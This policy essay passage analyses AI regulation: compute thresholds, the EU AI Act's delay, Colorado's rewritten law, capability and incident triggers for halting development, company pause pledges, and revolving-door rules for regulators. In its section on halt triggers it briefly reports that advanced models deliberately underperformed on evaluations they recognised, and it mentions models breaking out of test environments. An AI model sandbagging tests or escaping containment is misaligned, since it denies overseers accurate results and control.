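The threshold itself is less secure, because the Commission can change it through a delegated act. The AI Act directs the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper hardware brings more companies over the threshold, and they will want it raised. A threshold that follows the state of the art is also a poor measure of danger, since a model that could help someone make a weapon remains just as useful for that after better models appear.

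California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the line ten times higher and reserve their main duties for companies with large revenues.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluations, adversarial tests, security, incident reports | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
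| Who can change the compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Legislature | Legislature |
| Does crossing it halt anything? | No | No | No |

These duties are very similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined call for a safety plan, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The European Commission may, at its discretion, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but no numerical threshold requires it to do so.

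New York came closest to a halt with a bill that its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also lowered the penalties and defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by their spending on compute.

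The prohibition would have been a weak trigger anyway. Each developer would have decided for itself whether its model's risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued only afterwards. Not every amendment favoured developers. The first version counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The final version drops this test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

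### Working out a model's training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) could therefore fall on either side of the EU's threshold, depending on how much text its developer trains it on.

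| Training tokens | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 8 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) | 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No, by 4% |

To reach the American threshold, the same model would need about 83 trillion tokens.

Training compute is much easier to measure precisely than bank capital. A developer knows the model's size and the number of training tokens before it starts, and an outsider could check them against the bills for chips and electricity. But the developer does the counting, and one that wants to avoid the EU's duties can plan to stop training at 8 trillion tokens.

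### Computation the threshold misses

Developers do a lot of computing after the initial training run. They fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The laws are meant to include this work. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The EU's total is also cumulative. The smaller model in the table is 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations below the EU's threshold, so fine-tuning it on another 400 billion tokens would put it over.

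Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, is harder to catch. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of text and a model a tenth of its size trains on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, at two per parameter per token, and training the small model takes another 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

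The National Law Review reports that the first version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. JD Supra points out that California's law has no explicit rule on distilled models, and New York's final definition, which follows California's, has none either.

None of the thresholds counts the computation a model does when people use it. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more time. If the smaller model in the table writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, it uses 100 times as much computation on the question, but its training compute stays at 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Training compute also stays the same when a developer gives a model new tools or sets a thousand copies to work together.

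Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which companies to examine, because it is easy to measure and known in advance. It would be a poor reason to shut a project down, since a compute limit would stop some harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. Early warning signs at banks were likewise a reasonable way to choose which banks to examine, but a poor reason to close one.

### The campaign to stop the clock in Europe

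The AI Act also triggers duties on fixed dates. Those for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later.

The campaign to delay the EU AI Act, known as "stop the clock", grew in mid-2025. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland suggested a possible pause at a meeting of ministers in June, while the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. The Commission was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Mercedes-Benz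 asked for a two-year pause. SpaceDaily reports that they wanted it to cover general-purpose models too. The Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

Four months later, the European Commission proposed a delay after all. Under its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case it never did. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

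| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after its decision, by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after its decision, by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal would have replaced a fixed date with a Commission decision on whether the standards were good enough, and companies could have lobbied the Commission over that decision. Parliament and the governments kept only the proposal's final deadlines. Their law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

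*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's requests. It quotes the trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope, which both wanted to wait at least 12 months after standards or similar help became available. The Commission adopted this design, but with a shorter wait for most systems and a final deadline. Meta wanted to pause the act's implementation and enforcement altogether. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, also linked the delay to criticism from large technology companies.

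The resemblance shows that the industry got much of what it requested, but the official reason for the delay was also true. Standards turn a vague legal duty, such as making a system "accurate", into tests that a company can run, and the bodies that write them were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this lateness as part of the reasoning for the delay. Some countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The final regulation also cites missing guidance and "common specifications", which are the Commission's own job, so the Commission argued for more time partly because its own work was unfinished.

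The details of the delay fit this explanation fairly well. The leading AI developers would have gained most from a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that those duties stayed in force. A code of practice already explained these duties, while the high-risk rules had no finished standards. But the duties had also applied for months by the time the Commission made its proposal, and suspending a rule already in effect attracts more attention than postponing a future one. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the shift in policy and the industry's intent are both clear, but it remains an open question how much of the delay would have happened without the lobbying.

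Some effects of the delay will last well beyond 2027. The act generally exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin, until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without following the rules. Under the old date, it would have had to launch by August 2026 to be exempt.

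A fixed date would be easier to defend if the law also specified what happens when standards are late. It could require companies to meet the general duties by their own methods until the standards are ready, and to record how they did so. Under the AI Act, companies faced heavy penalties under rules that nobody had finished explaining, so a delay looked sensible even to people who supported the rules.

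### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, with a start date of February 2026. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' effects every year. Legislators first moved the start to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Then, on 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts in January 2027.

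The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still disclose their use of AI in these decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay even this narrower law.

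Technology companies had argued that the original act would drive business out of the state. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between the act's critics and groups that wanted more regulation, and LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* also mentions Musk's lawsuit, a court injunction and an intervention by the US Justice Department. The industry didn't have to win over Governor Polis, who had expressed reservations when he signed the act. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the rewrite to scrutiny from both Polis and the federal government.

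The long wait before the start date did the most damage. It gave opponents the 2025 legislative session to weaken the act, and the first postponement gave them the 2026 session as well. Each delay also rewarded companies that had done nothing to prepare. They saved the cost of complying, and when the next deadline approached they could truthfully say they weren't ready.

### Triggers that would halt development

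A law could order a developer to stop when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This would address the danger more directly than a compute threshold. New York's law requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use, but lets each developer choose its own.

Test results are noisy, so it matters who runs the tests. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that completes at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 52% would, by chance, score below 50 in about 31% of attempts. If its developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the model's chance of avoiding the ban would be about 67%.

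The model may distort the result as well. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which advanced models deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognised. Outside testers could guard against both problems, but developers often give them less access than they give their own staff. The rule for untested models matters at least as much. If the law bans only models that fail a test, untested models are legal, but if it bans any model that an independent laboratory hasn't cleared, the developer has to get the test done.

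A law could also halt a developer after a certain number of serious incidents. The effect of such a rule depends mostly on how the law defines a serious incident. In New York, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any loss of control. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads this as covering a model that breaks out of its test environment, but notes that the government could still act only on large events.

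A trigger based on incidents would punish developers for honest reporting, because they are usually the first to know about an incident and their own reports would trigger the shutdown. New York also accepts reports from the public, which helps a little. A simple count of incidents would also be unfair to popular products, since a careful company with 500 million users may well have more incidents than a careless one with five million. The law would need to use a rate instead, and companies would then argue over how to measure use.

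Mehta's own proposal copies the risk-weighted capital rules that regulators tightened for banks after 2008. Developers would have to apply stronger safeguards to riskier models they use internally. The main risk score is a model's training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect. With factors of 0.8 and 0.5, the larger model in the earlier example would score 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Two more measures cover how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave and how consistently it behaves under that pressure. Bad results would lead to tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits.

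A developer could halve that score by rating the model's reach at 0.25 instead of 0.5. Banks have gamed their own risk weights in this way, and Mehta borrows the remedies, including standard tables for the factors and outside audits. A harder problem is that both factors are measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a competitor releases a system more autonomous than any existing one, every other model's score falls, although none has become safer.

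Only part of the scheme would be automatic. A model that crossed a danger threshold declared in advance could face tighter controls at once. For industry-wide rules, a government coordinator would have to respond to an index of how fast AI is advancing by explaining publicly whether it was tightening them, but the final decision would be the coordinator's. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the US agencies Mehta has in mind can demand the reports.

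| Trigger | Who measures | Who can switch it off | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Developer, or an independent laboratory if the law requires one | Whoever sets the test and the pass mark | Work continues, unless the law requires clearance first |
| Incident count | Developer, with some reports from outsiders | Whoever classifies the incidents | Work continues |
| Mehta's safeguards | Developer, subject to audit | Coordinator; developers, during the pilot | Work continues under existing safeguards |

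Mehta also wants the coordinator's powers to expire unless legislators renew them, because a government could use them to spy on or coerce developers. The worry is reasonable, but an expiry date would favour the industry. Unlike drug companies, AI developers would have no reason to want renewal, and could end the scheme by persuading legislators to do nothing.

Mehta acknowledges two ways the comparison with banks fails. Auditors can check a bank's assets against its debts, but there are no such accounts for AI capability. If capital rules fail, a central bank can lend money to stop a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has spread. The scheme could also create false confidence by attaching precise ratios to rough estimates.

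### Company pledges to pause

The closest thing to an automatic halt has been companies' own promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

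These promises weakened as models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax its requirements, if it publicly disclosed doing so, when a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pause commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. It argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

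That argument may be correct, which is why such a pledge is hard to keep. The pledge has the same weakness as the government's promise in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. A promise to pause is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away, but by the time the model is close, the company has competitors to worry about and is the only judge of its own promise. OpenAI's condition also lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standards. A law that bound every major developer would resolve Anthropic's objection, at least within the countries that passed it.

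The laws in California and New York do a little to hold large developers to their safety promises. A developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and can face a penalty if it doesn't. But it can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also avoid the risk of a penalty by promising less in the first place.

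## Cooling-off periods for officials who leave for industry

Even with a numerical trigger, officials have to check a developer's compute figures, classify its incidents and judge whether it followed its own safety framework. The developer may be able to offer those officials jobs at several times their salary. Cooling-off periods limit what officials may do for such companies after they leave. Legislatures pass these limits easily and tend to keep them. Massachusetts adopted the first state law in 1962, and only 11 US states now have no restrictions, according to Crawford's *The Buzz* (2025). It is much less clear whether cooling-off periods change how officials behave.

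### What the rules forbid

The strictest rule is an employment ban, which keeps former officials from working for certain companies. A contact ban lets them take the job but not lobby their former office. A ban on particular matters stops them only from representing someone in a specific case, contract or investigation they dealt with in government.

US federal law seldom bans former officials from taking industry jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) names procurement officials and bank examiners as the exceptions. Other officials can start a new job immediately, subject to limits on their contact with the government.

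| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive branch employee | Represent others on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially | Life |
| Any executive branch employee | Represent others on a specific matter that was under their responsibility in their last year | 2 years |
| Senior officials | Contact their former agency to seek official action on any subject | 1 year, or 2 for cabinet secretaries |
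| Senior bank examiners | Work for a bank they examined | 1 year |
| Former senators | Lobby Congress | 2 years |
| Senior congressional staff | Lobby their former employer in Congress | 1 year |

Suppose a senior official at an AI regulator reviews a company's new model and then joins that company. The official can never represent the company in that review and can't contact the agency about anything for a year, but can tell colleagues from the first day which arguments the reviewers find convincing. The lifetime ban also covers only matters that involve specific parties, so an official who wrote the definition of a frontier model for the whole industry could lobby to change it as soon as the one-year ban ended.

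Former officials usually get around a contact ban by giving advice behind the scenes. Robert Khuzami, former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, joined a large law firm. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that Khuzami couldn't appear before the SEC for a year but could still advise the firm's lawyers and their clients. Former senators do much the same. The Nation's *Six Months After Leaving Office, Most US Senators Already Land Corporate Boards* found that over half of one departing class had joined corporate boards or lobbying-related firms during their own two-year ban.

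Violating the executive branch rules is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if wilful. Enforcement seems weak, at least against former members of Congress. A McClatchy analysis in the Miami Herald flagged three former members whose lobbying forms suggested that they or their teams had lobbied their old chamber too early. Former senator Russ Feingold, who supported the 2007 law that tightened the rules, said the law "doesn't mean much" without enforcement.

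Recent presidents have added longer bans by making their appointees sign ethics pledges, which Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* compares. A president can cancel a pledge at any time. Donald Trump's first pledge banned appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but he cancelled it as he left office in January 2021, when it would have begun to matter for most of them.

### Three ways a later job could matter

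Officials may go easy on companies that might hire them. If they do, a cooling-off period should make them stricter, because it makes the later job less valuable.

But a company that needs to defend itself against regulators may prefer to hire the toughest ones, since they know best how to build a case. Ambitious officials would then enforce the law vigorously to show their skill. If a cooling-off period makes the later job less valuable, it weakens this motive too, and enforcement gets softer.

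Officials may also do their jobs normally and sell access to their contacts after they leave. A cooling-off period wouldn't change how they behave in office, but it would delay the sale, and some contacts would have left their posts by the time the period ended.

| What officials offer employers | Conduct in office | Expected effect of a cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Softer on likely employers | Stricter enforcement |
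| Skill | Stricter | Softer enforcement |
| Contacts | Unchanged | Later and less effective lobbying |

A contact ban directly targets the sale of contacts. It does less to prevent leniency, because a company can still reward a former official with work that involves no contact with the government.

### Evidence on officials who change sides

Most research concerns the revolving door itself and doesn't test any rule. The clearest evidence is about contacts. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that former Senate staff who had become lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when the senator they had worked for left office. If clients had been paying only for knowledge of policy or procedure, which the lobbyists still had, revenue should not have fallen. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. Marginal Revolution's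 *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) adds that revenue also fell in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, so it is unlikely that clients were already leaving.

The result also means that about three-quarters of the revenue survived, so these lobbyists had more to sell than access to one senator. This is rather discouraging for cooling-off rules, because a contact keeps its value for as long as the senator stays in office, which may be decades, and a one-year ban only delays when the lobbyist can profit from it.

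Studies disagree on how officials behave before they leave. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) uses the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on civil cases between 1990 and 2007 to compare the motive to show skill with the motive to win favour. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which reported on an early draft, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive than their colleagues, more often naming chief executives as defendants or referring cases to the Justice Department.

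This is evidence against simple leniency, but the best lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers, whatever their motives. The sample also contains only cases that reached court, so it misses any that an official quietly dropped. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group POGO, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before a case would reach court.

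Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators and found that measures of a firm's risk tended to fall after the hire. This is more consistent with firms hiring for expertise than for protection. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, list the study among those that support the expertise explanation. They also warn that studies of hiring can mislead, because a firm may hire a former regulator to prepare for changes it has already planned.

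The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since they made broader claims and later patents cited them less.

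An examiner might be lenient towards a firm, and later work there, because they understand its applications unusually well. To account for this possibility, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms near the one that eventually hired the examiner. They explain in a summary for the Cato Institute that people care where they live, so an examiner who hopes to move to a city has a reason to please every possible employer there. Examiners were indeed also lenient towards these nearby firms, which never hired them.

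Leniency toward potential employers is probably a greater danger when few people see an official's decisions. Patent examiners make many decisions that hardly anyone else reads, whereas SEC trial lawyers make their reputations in public, in front of the firms that may hire them. Much of an AI regulator's work would resemble the patent examiner's. If a reviewer accepts a thin safety plan, outsiders are unlikely to notice, particularly if the full plan is confidential.

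Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced the whole careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business regulated more and enforced more strictly than those who didn't. This finding and the patent study's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The people who change sides may be unusually capable and energetic, and the prospect of an industry job may still make each of them a little more lenient than they would otherwise be.

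### Evidence on the rules themselves

Far fewer studies test whether a cooling-off period works. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, made use of the different times at which US states adopted these laws. The laws generally covered many state employees, including the commissioners who set electricity prices. If the prospect of a job with a utility had led commissioners to allow higher prices, prices should have fallen once a law passed.

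Using data from 1960 to 1996, Law and Long found that prices for industrial customers were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after states adopted the laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the fifth year, and prices for homes and shops did not change significantly. The temporary effect may be smaller than it looks, because industrial prices in these states were already an estimated 3% to 4% lower in the five years before the laws passed, though that gap could be chance.

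Law and Long suggest two reasons why prices caught up. Electricity companies have thin margins, so commissioners eventually have to let them pass on higher costs. The companies may also have switched to other methods, such as campaign contributions or heavier lobbying. Industrial customers are organised too, and the laws didn't stop them from hiring former commissioners, which may be why they were the only ones to benefit.

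The one-year contact ban for senior federal officials generally applies only above a certain basic salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues searched nearly 22 million yearly pay records for employees who stayed just below the threshold. They found an unusual cluster there in 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In those agencies, about half of the people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold kept their pay below it, and those who gave up the most lost about $6,400 a year.

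An official can make money by turning down a raise that would trigger the contact ban. Suppose a lawyer turns down an extra $6,000 a year for two years, losing $12,000, and then joins a firm for $400,000 a year. If the ban would have reduced the first year's pay at the firm by a tenth, avoiding it saved the lawyer $40,000.

Employees mostly stayed under the salary threshold by accepting slower promotion and smaller raises. They had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier on, so they were not poor performers. They were also more likely to leave and become lobbyists. The SEC provides a good check because its staff were largely exempt from the ban between 2003 and 2014, and their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

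Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the end of the exemption to measure how the ban affected enforcement. They compared SEC attorneys who earned up to $5,000 above the threshold with those who earned up to $5,000 below it. Once the ban applied, the higher-paid group brought more enforcement actions and more fraud cases relative to the lower-paid group. This is the most direct evidence that a cooling-off period makes regulators stricter. But few attorneys remained in the higher-paid group, since 94% of the sample was below the threshold after 2014. Those who accepted the higher pay may have been planning to stay at the SEC anyway, and they might have become stricter for reasons other than the ban.

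From these results they built a model to estimate what other policies would do.

| Change | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the contact ban to two years | 0.5% lower | 0.13% lower |
| Abolish the contact ban | 1.7% higher | About 0.2% higher |
| Double the expected cost of being caught showing leniency | 50% lower | 4.1% lower |

The percentages depend on many assumptions, and nobody knows what it would take to double that cost. The ranking is still plausible, because giving up more pay lets officials avoid a longer ban but not a colleague who rechecks their decisions.

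Since 2007, congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their former employers for a year after leaving. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff moved below that salary threshold after the rule began. Those who moved were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more when they started lobbying, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that fewer of the staff covered by the ban became lobbyists, but that demand for their uncovered colleagues rose.

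The rules have some effect, and people work hard to avoid them. A law for an AI regulator could at least close the easiest loophole by covering everyone who reviews models or drafts rules, whatever their salary.

### Britain's committee and Rishi Sunak

For decades, Britain's former ministers and most senior former officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking an outside job, generally for two years after leaving office. The committee could recommend conditions and publish its letters of advice, but it couldn't impose fines or stop anyone from taking a job.

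Two of the committee's last letters, published in October 2025, gave advice on Rishi Sunak's paid, part-time roles as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Sunak said the pay would go to a charity. As prime minister, an office he left in July 2024, he had hosted the first international AI Safety Summit and set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models.

The committee saw no sign that Sunak had made decisions in office to earn either job. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic says that he had no one-to-one meetings with the company, although he met its chief executive at a round table in May 2023. Microsoft had closer ties to the government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that role notes contracts worth more than £1 billion a year and a £2.5 billion investment in the UK that Sunak had announced as prime minister. In both cases the committee worried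 more about his inside information and influence, at a time when companies were lobbying hard over AI regulation.

It advised that, for two years after leaving office, Sunak should not lobby the UK government for either company, start contact with it on their behalf or advise them on government contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics, but not on policies where his work as prime minister created a conflict. Both companies agreed to keep his role separate from lobbying.

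These conditions restricted Sunak less than they appeared to. The two years ran from July 2024 to July 2026, so only about nine months remained when the letters appeared. The duty not to use confidential information continues, and as an MP Sunak is also subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying. The lobbying conditions covered only the UK government, though AI companies have at least as much at stake in Washington and Brussels. Compliance depended on Sunak and the companies keeping their word. Nobody has shown that any of them broke it, but the committee could not have punished them if they had.

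The committee closed on 13 October 2025, four days after it last updated the two letters. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, had told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, took over its work on former ministers. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on the most senior civil servants and special advisers, while departments still handle the vast majority of cases themselves, according to the commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

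The government also introduced a sanction for former ministers who seriously breach the rules. Under the new ministerial code, set out in a statement by the minister Thomas-Symonds (2025), the prime minister may ask them to repay their severance. Severance is a quarter of a year's ministerial salary, or about £17,000 for a cabinet minister, which a technology company could easily cover. Ministers who serve less than six months are expected to forgo severance under the same code, so they would have nothing to repay. The prime minister also decides whether to ask for repayment, and will often be from the same party as the former minister, or from a rival party with its own reasons to act.

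Isabel Doverty, the committee's last chair, warned that restructuring alone was not enough, according to Markson's *The end of Acoba* (2025). The government's own advisers on the new Ethics and Integrity Commission agreed in July 2026 and said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). They also wanted to raise fines tenfold, to £75,000, for lobbyists who break the separate lobbying rules, according to Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown* (2026). The Ethics and Integrity Commission can't investigate anyone itself. The Civil Service Commission began consulting on changes to its part of the rules in June, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*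 (2026).

### Moves between AI companies and government

People have moved between AI and government in both directions, often within months.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher, then founder of a safety nonprofit | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House adviser on AI, 2025 |
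| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer until 2021, then an executive at Scale AI | Director of the White House science office, 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency until February 2024 | OpenAI board, June 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| George Osborne | UK finance minister until 2016 | OpenAI, announced December 2025 |

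A one-year contact ban would have allowed Nakasone and Kelly to take these jobs when they did. An employment ban would have delayed them, but it's not obvious what the delay would have prevented. Kelly's institute had signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in 2024, but it had no power to punish a developer or block a model, so it had little leniency to offer. Osborne had been out of government for nine years, longer than any cooling-off period in these rules.

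Cooling-off periods also don't cover people who arrive from industry. Krishnan came from the firm whose founders helped to fund Leading the Future, while Christiano had spent years working on AI safety. Both brought expertise the government lacked, and views they had formed outside it. For a year, new federal officials generally have to stay out of specific cases that involve a recent employer, but they can still work on general policy that affects it.

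A forthcoming study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee examines SEC staff who review filings from companies to which they have indirect connections. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* says the research suggests that professional loyalties last longer and reach further than bans of one or two years account for. Shares are a more concrete problem for AI staff. An engineer who joins a regulator while holding stock in a former employer can lose money by enforcing the law, so requiring new officials to sell their shares may matter more than any rule that applies when they leave.

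### What long bans would cost an AI regulator

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and most people who know how to do it work for them. A regulator needs some of those people, and many will later want to return to industry. A long ban on returning could deter them from joining the regulator and leave it with staff whom the companies can easily mislead, which would also serve the industry.

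The evidence on recruitment is mixed. The model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues predicts that doubling the contact ban would deter very few recruits, but it averages over many kinds of work and assumes that people can dodge the ban. Law and Long found larger effects in a small sample of 97 departing utility commissioners. Those whose states barred them from working on their previous cases served about three years less and were much less likely to go into the private sector. Law and Long also mention several attorneys who left New York's state government after the state restricted post-government jobs in 1987. A Boston University study that Crawford describes found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states adopted such restrictions.

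Until September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission required some former staff to get clearance before working on matters involving the agency. It ended this requirement partly to make hiring easier. In its notice, *Rules of Practice* (2026), the agency explains that the rule "chilled" the hiring of economists and technologists, who face no such requirement at most other agencies. Its other reasons included overlap with federal law. The claim about hiring is believable, but the agency has an interest in making it because it wants fewer restrictions on its own staff.

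For engineers, the kind of ban matters more than its length. AI companies hire them to build models, so a ban on contacting officials has almost no effect on them, but a ban on working for those companies could cost them a lot of money. Suppose a regulator pays an engineer $200,000 and a developer offers $800,000. If the engineer can't find other suitable work, a one-year employment ban means losing $800,000 in pay and a year's experience in a field where skills date quickly.

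The regulator could keep paying former staff during the ban. In this example, paid leave would reduce the engineer's loss to $600,000. If 10 of the regulator's 50 engineers left each year, the leave would add $2 million to a $10 million payroll. That is a lot for an agency funded by appropriations, but if five large developers shared the cost through a levy, each would pay only $400,000 a year.

Higher salaries would also help, by making officials less eager to leave. In an experiment in Mexico, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2013) found that public jobs advertised at a higher wage attracted applicants who were more able and no less committed to public service. But governments are unlikely to match what AI companies pay their best researchers, so higher salaries would only narrow the gap.

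Banning fewer people from fewer jobs would have fewer drawbacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should vary with the agency a person leaves and the role they take. An AI regulator could apply a contact ban to all its staff, but bar them from working for a company only if they had decided that company's case. US bank examiners and board members of California's privacy agency already have rules of this kind.

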